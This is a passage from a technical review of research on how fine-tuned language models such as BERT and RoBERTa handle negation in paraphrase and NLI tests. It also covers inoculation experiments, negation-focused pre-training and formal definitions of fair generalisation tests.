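On the two negation tests, BERT predicted "different" for 81.4% of the pairs where that was right and 81.6% of the pairs where it was wrong, so it did not distinguish between them. RoBERTa's perfect score on the first test also means little, because it predicted "different" for 88.6% of the pairs in the second. A model could produce nearly the same results by predicting "different" whenever only one question contains "not".

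The second test also requires knowledge of opposites. BERT failed 69.4% and RoBERTa 100% of pairs that contain no "not", such as "more optimistic" and "less pessimistic". The label is also debatable, because someone who is not negative may not be positive either. Similarly, one of the two questions about tigers and insects calls for a yes or no, and the other for the name of an animal.

More seriously, the released version of the test in the Sean and Ethan row labelled the pairs as having the same meaning, apparently by mistake. Luz de Araujo and Roth found the error and corrected it. If Ribeiro and colleagues used the wrong label to calculate the failure rates, the true rates would be 28.6% for BERT and 0% for RoBERTa.

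RoBERTa's other results make this likely. It labelled every pair like the one about Nicole and Heather "different". If the published rate is right, it must also have labelled every pair like the one about Sean and Ethan "same". It would then have separated the two kinds of relation perfectly but labelled every pair wrongly.

With the corrected rate, at least 98.6% of RoBERTa's answers on each of the last five tests match a simple rule: answer "different" if the names or nouns change order, and "same" otherwise. BERT's answers match the rule in 66% to nearly 100% of cases. The overlap shortcut would instead make a model answer "same" when the names are swapped. BERT fine-tuned on QQP had mostly seemed to follow that shortcut on PAWS, so its errors on one set of reordered questions do not predict its errors on another.

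### Fine-tuning on the tests themselves

Luz de Araujo and Roth extended inoculation to the whole CheckList suite and also tested BERT on functions it had not been trained on. A function is one behaviour, such as classifying a negated positive statement as negative, and several functions make up a capability, such as negation.

They first fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, QQP or SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. They then continued training on a mixture of that dataset and about half of the matching CheckList examples, and used the other examples to choose settings and for testing. In separate runs, they left out one function, a whole capability or one of the three test types, and tested BERT on what they had left out.

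Their combined score, *G*, is the harmonic mean of the average pass rate on the suite, *s*, and the score on the original test set, *d*:

*G* = 2*sd* / (*s* + *d*).

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a model can't make up for a poor original score by passing the suite. Rearranging the formula gives *s* = *Gd* / (2*d* − *G*). The table shows *G*, with the approximate suite pass rate *s* in brackets, calculated by assuming that *d* is the same for every column after suite training.

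| Task | No suite training | Functions seen in training | One function left out | Capability left out | Test type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 (61%) | 93.9 (97%) | 90.0 (89%) | 80.4 (72%) | 71.9 (60%) |
| Paraphrase | 74.7 (63%) | 94.3 (97%) | 79.2 (70%) | 75.9 (65%) | 75.3 (64%) |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 (56%) | 89.8 (97%) | 68.2 (58%) | 63.5 (51%) | 62.9 (51%) |

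BERT passed about 97% of the new examples of functions it had trained on. For paraphrase, only about a fifth of the improvement carried over to a new function, and almost none to a new capability. For reading comprehension, BERT hardly improved on new functions, and its pass rate fell on new capabilities. On these two tasks, BERT had mostly learned to handle new sentences from familiar templates.

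Sentiment is the exception, with more than three quarters of the improvement carrying over to a new function and nearly a third to a new capability. The missing "neutral" label may explain part of this. During training on the suite, Luz de Araujo and Roth represented "neutral" as a probability of 1/2 for each label, an output that BERT's earlier training had not required. Neutral sentences occur in more than one capability, so BERT could learn to give this answer even when the researchers left one capability out. Some of the improvement would then come from learning the test's labels rather than learning language. The averages cover all functions, so they do not show how much BERT improved on negation.

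A test can be harder for a model when training leaves out one function than when it leaves out the whole capability. The pairs about "dating" and "lying to" come from nearly identical templates, but swapping the names preserves the meaning only for "dating". A model trained on just one of these functions may learn to predict that function's label whenever it sees the template, and so get the other function entirely wrong. A model trained on neither function would not have learned this rule.

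The results also depended on keeping the original data in the mixture. When Luz de Araujo and Roth continued training on the suite alone, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.7% to 82.3%, and its share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. The SQuAD model still passed nearly all the minimum functionality tests it had trained on. Some models passed the invariance tests by always choosing something like the first word or a full stop.

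The training objective for invariance tests permits this. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities a model gives to each label *k* before and after the change, the loss is

−Σ *p*(*k*) log *q*(*k*).

This is zero when the model gives the same label with complete certainty both times, even if that label is wrong. After continued training on only the invariance and directional tests, a sentiment model labelled 95% of the SST-2 test sentences negative, about twice the true share.

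*Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with a suite of 3,728 examples for detecting hate speech. One of the 11 capabilities the suite tests is negation, with examples such as "No [group] deserves to die", which is not hateful. Fine-tuning BERT on the suite improved its accuracy on functions left out of training but not on capabilities left out, and lowered its scores on ordinary hate speech data.

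Researchers can tell a model what a test expects instead of training it on the test's templates. For *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023), the same two researchers wrote a short instruction for each function, for example that typos in a question don't affect its answer, and added these to the prompts of seven models. The instructions lowered the average performance of the smaller models but raised that of models with about 3 billion parameters or more. Some of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the instruction for the function they were testing. This procedure didn't change the models' weights, so the models could not have learned the templates from it.

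## Inference pairs in which the negation decides the answer

CheckList takes its negated sentences from short templates, and the clauses added in the stress tests don't affect the answer. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) instead added "not" to the main verbs of ordinary NLI sentences, where it often changes the correct label. Fine-tuned models did much worse on these pairs. Retraining on some of them helped a lot for two datasets but very little for MNLI, and Hossain and colleagues suggested that the models might be unable to learn how negation works.

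### How often negation occurs, and how often it matters

Hossain and colleagues first trained a small neural network to detect negations, including prefixes and suffixes such as the "im-" in "impossible". With it, they found a negation in 17% to 30% of sentences in reviews, conversations, books and news, and in 9% of sentences in Wikipedia. They also ran it on SNLI, MNLI and RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment). RTE is much smaller than the other two, with 5,767 pairs, and has only two labels, "entailment" and "no entailment".

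They then read 100 pairs with a negation from each dataset and judged whether removing the negation would change the label. For example, if a man "with no shirt on" is performing with a baton, he is doing something with it whether or not he wears a shirt, so removing the negation would not change the label.

| Dataset | Sentences with a negation | Unimportant negations | – in entailments | – in contradictions | – in neutral pairs |
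|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.2% | 76% | 77% | 75% (no entailment) | – |
| SNLI | 1.2% | 48% | 38% | 24% | 93% |
| MNLI | 22.6% | 52% | 78% | 24% | 83% |

With 100 pairs per dataset, the overall figures could be off by about ten points. Still, a model can evidently ignore a large share of the negations in all three datasets without making a mistake.

Models also can't learn the intended rule very well from the important negations in MNLI, because most of them occur in contradictions. Williams and colleagues found that 48% of the MNLI development pairs with a negation are contradictions. If about three quarters of the negations in contradictions are important, compared with about a fifth in the other pairs, then contradictions contain nearly four fifths of all the important negations. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation will therefore be right on most of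 the pairs with an important negation.

Unimportant negations can also hide a model's weakness in the test results. In their 2022 analysis of eight other datasets, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Its F1 score was 0.93 on examples without a negation and 0.91 on those with one. Among the latter, it was 0.92 when the negation was unimportant and 0.67 when it was important. Only about 20 QNLI examples had an important negation, so the 0.67 figure is very rough. SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, had almost 100 such examples, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86.

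### Four versions of each pair

For the new test, Hossain and colleagues drew 500 random pairs from each of the three datasets. They negated the main verb of each premise and each hypothesis, then combined the sentences to get three new pairs from every original, or 4,500 in all. Two people labelled each new pair independently, and another settled their disagreements. One of the SNLI pairs gives these four versions:

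| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | Entailment |
| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | Neutral |
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | Contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | Neutral |

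People working on computers must be near them, so the original pair is an entailment, and negating only the hypothesis makes it a contradiction. But people can be near a computer without working on it, so both pairs with a negated premise are neutral.

The labels follow a simpler pattern when the two sentences describe the same fact. In one MNLI pair, the premise mentions something standing on a lot that "had been vacant", which entails the hypothesis "The lot had been vacant". Negating either sentence gives a contradiction, and negating both gives an entailment again. To work out the new label, a model therefore has to know how the contents of the two sentences are related, as well as the old label and the position of the "not".

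In samples of the new pairs, 56% of the added negations were unimportant for RTE, 42% for SNLI and 43% for MNLI. In one RTE premise, for example, Dr. Pridi was forced into exile and Field Marshal Pibul returned to power. Negating the exile doesn't affect whether Pibul was a field marshal. The new pairs contain more important negations than the original datasets do, but a score on them still covers both important and unimportant ones.

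### Results without retraining

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on each original training set, then tested them on the original development set and on the new pairs.

| Dataset | BERT: original → new | XLNet: original → new | RoBERTa: original → new | Majority baseline, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 66.1% → 57.6% | 69.9% → 60.9% | 75.8% → 62.5% | 78.9% |
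| SNLI | 89.9% → 44.4% | 90.6% → 51.5% | 91.6% → 51.9% | 56.5% |
| MNLI | 83.2% → 63.9% | 86.7% → 66.3% | 87.9% → 66.7% | 39.3% |

This did not show up in the in-distribution test. RoBERTa correctly labelled 88.0% of the MNLI development pairs that contain a negation, almost exactly its score on all the development pairs.

On RTE and SNLI, every model scored below the majority baseline. This is less serious than it sounds, because the original datasets have roughly equal numbers of each label, so the models could not have learned from them that 79% of the new RTE pairs would be "no entailment". The errors on pairs where only the hypothesis had a "not" are more informative. In RTE, 91% of these pairs were "no entailment", but RoBERTa got just 51.4% of them right, so it must have wrongly answered "entailment" for at least 40%. A model that overlooked the "not" would make roughly this many errors,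 because about half of the original RTE pairs are entailments.

On MNLI, RoBERTa scored 66.2% on the pairs with a negated premise and 70.4% on those with a negated hypothesis. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever just one of the sentences had an added "not" would have scored 45.8% and 47.6%. RoBERTa had learned something about negation from MNLI beyond this shortcut, though far from enough to match its ordinary accuracy.

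Part of the drop may come from how Hossain and colleagues chose the original pairs. They drew the pairs from the training and development sets because some of the test sets had no public labels. The models had probably seen many of these pairs during fine-tuning, and a model that had memorized an original label might have given the negated versions the same label.

### Retraining on 1,050 of the new pairs

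Next, Hossain and colleagues added 70% of the new pairs from each dataset (1,050 pairs) to that dataset's original training set. They fine-tuned the models again and tested them on the other 450.

| Dataset | BERT: before → after | XLNet: before → after | RoBERTa: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 59.3% → 83.8% | 61.1% → 87.3% | 64.4% → 88.2% |
| SNLI | 43.3% → 69.1% | 53.1% → 74.2% | 52.0% → 75.3% |
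| MNLI | 63.8% → 66.4% | 64.4% → 70.4% | 64.0% → 67.3% |

Because the gains were small on MNLI, whose texts are longer and more varied, they concluded that transformers "may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation" there. In inoculation terms, such small gains would point to a weakness in the model, but several features of the experiment make that conclusion doubtful.

The uneven distribution of labels accounts for much of the contrast between the datasets. A model can reach about 79% on the new RTE pairs by always answering "no entailment", and that alone would produce between 60% and 80% of each model's gain on RTE. Always choosing the most common label would produce a smaller part of the gains on SNLI, where this majority baseline is 56.5%. On MNLI, the models were already far above the baseline, so learning the most common label could not help them.

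One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the distance from the majority baseline, *b*, to a perfect score a model with accuracy *a* has covered:

(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Assuming that the 450 test pairs have the same mix of labels as all the new pairs, the result for the retrained RoBERTa is 44% on RTE, 43% on SNLI and 46% on MNLI. BERT and XLNet also did best on MNLI by this measure. So the retrained models were not unusually bad at negation on MNLI. They improved less there because they started higher, with RoBERTa at 41% before retraining.

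Dilution in the whole training set may partly explain why another thousand pairs added so little on MNLI, but it can't be the full explanation. 1,050 pairs are less than 0.3% of MNLI's training set, and the models made only three passes over the data. On RTE, the new pairs were at least 15% of the training data, and the models made 10 to 50 passes. But SNLI is larger than MNLI and also had only three passes, yet the models gained over 20 points there.

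Dilution among the negated sentences may explain the difference between the SNLI and MNLI results. Hossain and colleagues counted about 13,500 sentences with a negation in SNLI and about 200,000 in MNLI. The 1,050 new pairs contain about 1,400, so they supplied about one in eleven of the negated sentences in the SNLI mixture but only about one in 140 in the MNLI mixture, where the original negated examples often fit the shortcut. Min and colleagues needed only 405 added pairs to teach BERT about swapped subjects and objects, but those all had the same form and the same label. Removing most of the original negated pairs from MNLI before adding the new ones would test this explanation, as would inoculation with the new pairs.

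The size of the test matters less. A score of 67% on 450 pairs has a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 / 450), or 2.2 points. On MNLI, RoBERTa got 15 more pairs right after retraining, BERT 12 and XLNet 27. Chance could easily account for the RoBERTa and BERT gains, especially as versions of the same original share most of their words and each score apparently comes from one run. But chance could hardly have hidden a 20-point gain like those on SNLI.

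Disagreement about the labels also explains only a little. Hossain and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.85 for RTE, 0.81 for SNLI and 0.72 for MNLI. If the annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the final data, *p*ₑ was 0.34 for MNLI, so they agreed on about 82% of the pairs. The same calculation gives 95% for RTE and 89% for SNLI.

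The MNLI labels are therefore the least certain, and no model should be expected to match all of them. But if the person settling the disagreements sided with each annotator equally often, a single annotator would match about 91% of the final MNLI labels. The retrained models scored more than 20 points lower.

In this experiment, mixing a thousand extra pairs into MNLI in the usual way helped these three models little. The models might still learn negation from more pairs, or from training data with fewer examples that the shortcut answers correctly.

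### "It is not true that"

In Hossain and colleagues' pairs, "not" can change the label in several ways. Sullivan (2024), in *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners*, avoids this problem by using external negation, a prefix such as "it is not true that" that denies the whole sentence after it. The correct label for the negated hypothesis then follows directly from the label for the original.

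- If the premise entails *h*, it contradicts "it is not true that *h*".
- If the premise contradicts *h*, it entails "it is not true that *h*". This step uses the law of the excluded middle, by which either a statement or its negation must be true.
- If the premise leaves *h* open, it leaves the negation open too.

A model that can already classify the original pair therefore only has to swap "entailment" and "contradiction" when the prefix is present, without further information about computers or vacant lots.

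Sullivan found that models fine-tuned on NLI datasets effectively ignored the prefix. Several strong models failed to learn the law of the excluded middle for a single prefix, even after extensive fine-tuning. Others learned it for one prefix but could not apply it to similar ones. Sullivan concluded that transformers do not learn to reason logically when fine-tuned for NLI, and questioned whether they can learn the role of negation from examples at all.

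The initial failure is weak evidence for this, because ordinary NLI data does little to train a model to use such a prefix. The failure after extensive fine-tuning is better evidence of a weakness in those particular models than anything in the retraining experiment of Hossain and colleagues. The rule is simple and the labels follow from logic, so the two main doubts about the MNLI pairs, ambiguous labels and varied content, apply less here.

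Other models learned the rule, so the weakness is not common to all transformers. But they failed on similar prefixes, much as a BiLSTM in the earlier result learned to disregard "and false is not true" and did no better on another phrase. Training on a single prefix fits two rules equally well: "swap the labels when this string of words appears" and "swap the labels when something denies the whole sentence". The models' failure to learn the second rule counts against them, because they had read many such phrases in pre-training, but the fine-tuning data did not require it.

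### Further pre-training aimed at negation

If models learn too little about negation during pre-training, researchers could train them further on it before fine-tuning. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) designed two tasks for this purpose that need no human labels. In the first, a model reads a Wikipedia sentence and predicts whether the next sentence contains a negation.

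The second task, which usually worked better, is a variation on the next-sentence task from BERT's original pre-training. A program reverses the meaning of the next sentence by adding or removing a negation, and the model has to tell the real continuation from the reversed one. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", the sentence "It didn't display any images" is a sensible continuation and "It displayed some images" is not. The program handles only "not", "n't" and "never". It correctly reversed 96 of the 100 sentences checked.

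Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT and RoBERTa on 500,000 to a million such examples, then fine-tuned them as usual. They mainly evaluated the models on CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers had written three edited versions of each passage, one paraphrasing the negation, one changing what it applies to, and one removing it. With the second task, the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 57.3%. The share of questions it answered correctly for the original passage and all three edits rose from 2.4% to 17.6%. The larger RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.0%, and its score on the stricter measure rose from 29.6% to 34.0%.

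Rezaei and Blanco also tested the models' zero-shot transfer to the 4,500 pairs made by Hossain and colleagues. The table shows the results before and after the second pre-training task.

| Model | RTE, new pairs | SNLI, new pairs | MNLI, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.7% → 74.5% | 44.8% → 47.4% | 63.5% → 65.0% |
| BERT, larger | 53.4% → 78.9% | 50.0% → 52.7% | 67.5% → 67.7% |
| RoBERTa | 58.7% → 78.7% | 55.2% → 54.6% | 67.1% → 66.5% |
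| RoBERTa, larger | 84.7% → 87.2% | 56.0% → 56.5% | 69.9% → 69.9% |
| Majority baseline | 78.9% | 56.5% | 39.3% |

The largest gain in the table, 25.5 points for the larger BERT on RTE, is almost certainly an artefact of the labels. The model's new score exactly equals the majority baseline, both overall and separately for negated premises (80.2%), negated hypotheses (91.0%) and pairs with both (65.6%). A model that answered "no entailment" for all 1,500 pairs would get the same results. On ordinary RTE pairs, however, this BERT scored 66.5%, while always giving the same answer would yield only about 53%, so it had apparently learned to answer "no entailment" whenever a sentence contained a "not".

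The larger RoBERTa, by contrast, scored well above the baseline when the premise was negated (91.0% against 80.2%) and when both sentences were negated (79.8% against 65.6%). It roughly equalled the baseline when only the hypothesis was negated (90.8% against 91.0%). But it had already reached 84.7% without the extra pre-training, so better general pre-training helped it more than the task aimed at negation did.

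On MNLI, the extra training changed the scores by at most 1.5 points. For comparison, Rezaei and Blanco include two earlier methods that also train models on negated text. These methods either left MNLI accuracy within three points of the ordinary models or lowered it. If the models had simply lacked experience with "not", these methods should have helped more.

Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, extended the first task to over 200 negation cues and to small Llama and Qwen models. Affixal cues, such as "unable", produced the largest gains on CondaQA. The larger RoBERTa rose from 54.1% to 68.0%, but most of that gain probably has little to do with negation. Rezaei and Blanco had measured 64.9% for the same model without extra pre-training, and in Tan and Blanco's own control it scored 63.9% after continued training on ordinary next-sentence prediction, with no negation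 in the sentences. The control lowered the accuracy of the other three models they tested on it, so the negation task may still have helped those.

Pre-training aimed at negation again produced uneven gains on NLI tests when Tan and Blanco fine-tuned the models on SNLI. On ScoNe-NLI, which tests whether a model can tell which part of a sentence a negation applies to, BERT improved by at most 1.8 points and RoBERTa by 0.2. When they instead fine-tuned models on the training sets of ScoNe-NLI and the negated part of MoNLI, another purpose-built test, accuracy exceeded 99% on several test subsets. Models of this kind can thus learn some inferences with negation almost perfectly from suitable examples, even though pre-training aimed at negation hardly helps.

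### What remains hard about the MNLI pairs

One experiment helps to separate the difficulty of "not" from the difficulty of the sentences around it. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, prompted two small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, without fine-tuning them. They began with simple artificial sentences, such as "John did not visit PlaceA" followed by "John visited PlaceA". Qwen was right almost every time, and still scored 98.9% when the prompt also contained two irrelevant sentences.

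Doan and colleagues used MNLI pairs in the style of Hossain and colleagues. They selected 155 sets of four versions of a pair, in which negating one sentence reverses the answer and negating both restores it. Qwen got 80.2% of the pairs right, but got all four versions right in only 54.8% of the sets. Phi-4 Mini got 54.8% of the pairs right, and all four versions in 18.1% of the sets.

Qwen's errors were concentrated in certain sets. If they had been spread at random, it would have got all four versions right in about 41% of the sets (0.802⁴). The concentration suggests that the content of some sentences caused the errors more than the "not" did. To see that a negated sentence contradicts another, a model first has to recognise that both describe the same event, which is much harder with MNLI's long and varied sentences than with "John visited PlaceA".

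Qwen's 80.2% isn't directly comparable with the 66–70% of the retrained models, because Doan and colleagues kept only sets with a simple pattern of labels and included the original pairs. It also doesn't show what retraining would achieve. The drop on the negated MNLI pairs therefore still holds for BERT and RoBERTa, and the larger RoBERTa remained at 69.9% in 2025. The explanation that such models cannot learn negation has much less support, because a thousand diluted examples were not a strong test of it.

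## A formal definition of a fair generalisation test

The results on negated MNLI pairs were hard to interpret because nobody had established what a model could learn from the training data. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed establishing this before testing a model. They call a test fair only if the training data suffice for the generalisation it requires. Otherwise, a failure may come from "a data limitation that no model could overcome". The verb-frequency control in HANS does not meet this standard.

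### A learner that memorises single steps

The definition starts from a composition tree, which breaks a problem into small steps. The leaves of the tree are the words of the input. Every other node has a function that computes its value from those of the nodes directly below it, and the value at the top is the answer. In arithmetic, the values are numbers and the functions are operations such as addition. In NLI, the values are relations between phrases, for example that "dog" is more specific than "animal".

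If Dom(*c*) is the set of values that node *c* can have, a node *a* with the nodes *c*₁, …, *cₘ* below it has a function

*fₐ*: Dom(*c*₁) × … × Dom(*cₘ*) → Dom(*a*).

Geiger and colleagues then describe a simple baseline learner. It receives the tree and, for each training example, the correct value at every node. For each node, it keeps a table of the inputs it has seen and the value each produced. It answers a new example by looking up the value at each node, from the leaves to the root. The learner can combine known steps in new ways, but it can't produce a value for an input missing from a node's table.

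Training data are fair for a task if this learner learns the task perfectly from them. This happens if every function *fₐ* in the tree receives each of its possible inputs *i* in at least one training example.

### Eight sentences with "not" and "if–then"

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with sentences such as "if T then not F", where T is true and F is false. An "if-then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Half the sentences have "not" before the second part, and the other half have an operator, written here as "id", that leaves the truth value unchanged.

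| Set | Sentence | Lower step | Upper step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | if T then id F | id F = F | if T then F = F |
| Training | if T then not F | not F = T | if T then T = T |
| Training | if F then not T | not T = F | if F then F = T |
| Training | if F then id T | id T = T | if F then T = T |
| Test | if T then not T | not T = F | if T then F = F |
| Test | if T then id T | id T = T | if T then T = T |
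| Test | if F then not F | not F = T | if F then T = T |
| Test | if F then id F | id F = F | if F then F = T |

The learner needs eight facts: two about "not", two about "id" and four about "if–then". Each training sentence supplies two of them, with no repetition, so four sentences are just enough. The test sentences are all new, but every step in them also occurs in a training sentence.

Without "if F then not T", the training data no longer contain the value of "not T" or of "if F then F". The other three sentences are consistent with "not" always giving T and "if–then" copying its second part. A model's answers to "if T then not T" and "if F then id F" then depend on which interpretation it learns, so wrong answers would not be errors of reasoning.

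The labels for the lower steps matter just as much. A learner that sees all four training sentences with only their final truth values can't work out the value of "not T" from "if F then not T", even if it already knows what "if–then" means, because a sentence that begins "if F" is true whatever follows.

### An artificial task with quantifiers and negation

To test neural networks, Geiger and colleagues built a much larger task from sentences with two quantifiers ("every", "some", "no" or "not every") and an optional "does not". For example, "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "No tall kid does not kick some large rock". Each noun, verb, adjective and adverb position has 100 possible words, which allows more than 10²⁶ sentence pairs. Different nouns or verbs always count as unrelated, so a model needs to know only what the logical words mean and needs no knowledge of the world.

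A program translated each pair into formal logic, and Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, determined the label. Since 98% of the pairs would otherwise have been neutral, the researchers sampled them so that the three labels were equally common. They trained each model on 500,000 pairs and tested it on 10,000 others. In the hardest version, the training pairs came from the smallest set that meets the fairness condition. As expected, the baseline learner solved the task perfectly.

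The networks also received intermediate labels. For each pair of sentences, they learned to predict the relation between the sentences and between 11 pairs of matching parts, such as "happily kicks" and "kicks". The table shows the average of five runs on the hardest version, with 95% confidence intervals for the test scores.

| Model | How it combines the sentences | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
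| Average of word vectors | Separately | 88.0% | 54.0% (±0.3) |
| Tree network | Separately | 67.0% | 53.7% (±8.4) |
| LSTM | Separately | 98.4% | 52.5% (±2.8) |
| LSTM with attention | Compares words across sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% (±1.0) |
| Joint tree network | Together, step by step | 99.7% | 80.2% (±7.7) |
| Joint tree network with a richer composition function | Together, step by step | 99.9% | 90.3% (±2.7) |

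None of the four standard models scored as high as a simple rule that only counts negative words ("no", "not every" and "does not"). Geiger and colleagues point out that an entailed pair always contains an even number of these words, and a contradictory pair an odd number. A rule that answered "entailment" for even numbers and "contradiction" for odd ones would score 67%, even though it would get every neutral pair wrong.

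Geiger and colleagues blamed the models' architecture. Three of the standard models compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, and the LSTM with attention can't combine the sentences recursively. Doubling the size of the word vectors made almost no difference. The joint tree networks did better, but the researchers had built the correct tree into them, which isn't possible for ordinary text.

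A later result weakens the case against general-purpose models. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on the hardest version, again with intermediate labels, and it scored 88.5%, compared with 46.3% for a BiLSTM. BERT has no built-in tree, but it takes both sentences as one sequence and can compare their words in every layer. It had also been pre-trained, unlike the BiLSTM, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

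When the 2019 experiment withheld the intermediate labels, all six models failed the hardest version. The definition predicts this, because the baseline learner can't fill its tables without those labels. However, the labels had significantly helped only one of the four standard models, the average of word vectors, so missing labels can't have been the only obstacle for the other three. In the easiest version, where the training data was highly repetitive, the joint tree networks were perfect even without intermediate labels.

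### Fair for which learner?

A test is fair or unfair only relative to a tree. The tree for the artificial task treats each pair of premise quantifier and hypothesis quantifier as a single unit with its own table. Geiger and colleagues judge an earlier test by Veldhoen and Zuidema unfair by this standard, because it held out equivalences such as "Not all dogs bark" and "Some dogs don't bark", which were the only examples that showed certain entries in the table for "not all" with "some".

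But someone who knows what "not all" and "some" mean separately can recognise the equivalence without having seen the two together. Geiger and colleagues explain how to derive the tables for all 16 combinations from those for "every", "some" and "not". A learner that did this would need fewer examples, and it could pass some tests that are unfair to the baseline learner.

The baseline learner also keeps a separate table for every node. If "not" appears only in main clauses in the training data, the learner has no entries for "not" in a relative clause, although the rule is the same. A test that requires applying a familiar rule in a new position is therefore unfair by this definition, even though this ability is a large part of what people mean by generalising.

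The condition is sufficient for fairness, as Geiger and colleagues say, but their criticism of earlier tests can give the impression that it is also necessary. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) notes some confusion on this point. It discusses tests that fail the condition, in which a phrase such as "on the table" modifies the subject of a sentence although the training data never contain this combination. The paper suggests comparing models with people as an intuitive way to decide what to expect of the models.

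Models can also learn some things that their data don't show directly. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that transformers trained on only 10 million words scored above chance on grammatical phenomena for which the training text contained no direct positive evidence. Scoring above chance is a low bar, but a lack of direct evidence in the data evidently doesn't always make a test impossible.

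### When every step has been shown

Meeting the condition may not be enough for a network that has to discover the steps by itself. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) propose a different condition, coverage, which needs neither a tree nor intermediate labels. Two fragments of an input count as interchangeable if swapping them leaves the answer unchanged in at least *k* contexts in the training data and changes it in none. A test input is covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training input.

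They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on a two-step task,

*t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃),

with 50 symbols and randomly chosen functions. The main test used new combinations of steps that had all occurred in training. With 5,000 training examples, every one of these test inputs was already covered at *k* = 1. But even with 10,000 examples, the models learned inputs with strong evidence (a high *k*) much faster than those with weak evidence, some of which improved only after very long training. A single demonstration is enough for a lookup table but often not for a network.

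Intermediate labels can greatly improve generalisation. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six operations to strings of letters. When each operation replaced letters according to a random one-to-one table, models trained only on final outputs scored 0% on new sequences, while models also trained to produce the intermediate results were nearly perfect.

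With operations such as sorting and filtering, the models trained on final outputs seemed to generalise much better, but many of the new sequences of operations were equivalent to ones in the training data. For example, sorting a string before finding its most frequent letter doesn't change the answer. In one comparison, accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training data and 70% when all of them did. A test can therefore be fair without being informative. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point when they note that training and testing on every possible example would be fair.

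### Systematicity in quantifiers and negation

Later researchers controlled the training data in similar ways to test systematicity, the ability to use known words and rules in new combinations. (One such test is MoNLI, with which *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) applies the idea to BERT.)

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, studied how quantifiers affect entailment. With "some", the noun can be replaced by a more general one, so "Some puppies ran" entails "Some dogs ran". Quantifiers like "no" are downward monotone, which means the direction reverses, so "No cats ran" entails "No small cats ran".

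The experiment used eight quantifiers and seven ways of making a phrase more general or more specific. The smallest training set paired one quantifier with all seven changes and one change with all eight quantifiers, so it covered only 14 of the 56 combinations but included every quantifier and every change. On combinations not seen in training, BERT scored about 75%, while an LSTM and a tree-structured LSTM stayed near the chance level of 50%. BERT reached 100% once the training set also included one more upward and one more downward quantifier with every change.

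That success depended on the form of the sentences. Adding an adverb at the beginning, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", lowered the accuracy of all three models considerably. Relative clauses with quantifiers of their own caused more trouble. In the table, depth 1 means no such clause, and each further level adds one more nested clause.

| BERT's training data | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
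|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 46.9% | 46.2% | 46.8% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| Depths 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 49.9% |
| Depths 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.9% | 53.5% |
| Depth 3 only | 49.6% | 49.8% | 100% | – | – |

The MNLI row supports Yanaka and colleagues' warning that tests might "severely underestimate" models trained only on MNLI, because MNLI has few examples of these inferences. When they added suitable training data, BERT's accuracy on the simplest sentences rose from 46.9% to 100%, and its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (84.6% before, 84.4% after).

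The failures at greater depths are harder to assess because deeper sentences are unfair to a learner with a separate table for each node, but fair to one that uses the same table for "no" wherever it occurs. BERT evidently learned something in between, since it generalised partly to one extra level and hardly at all to two. Most strikingly, the model trained only on depth 3 could not handle simpler sentences made of the same parts.

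In *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) combined familiar logical words with new nouns and verbs. "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" contradict each other, whatever "blicket" and "wug" mean. The researchers trained four networks from scratch on an artificial language with quantifiers and negation, and all four scored 93–96% on new sentences made of familiar words.

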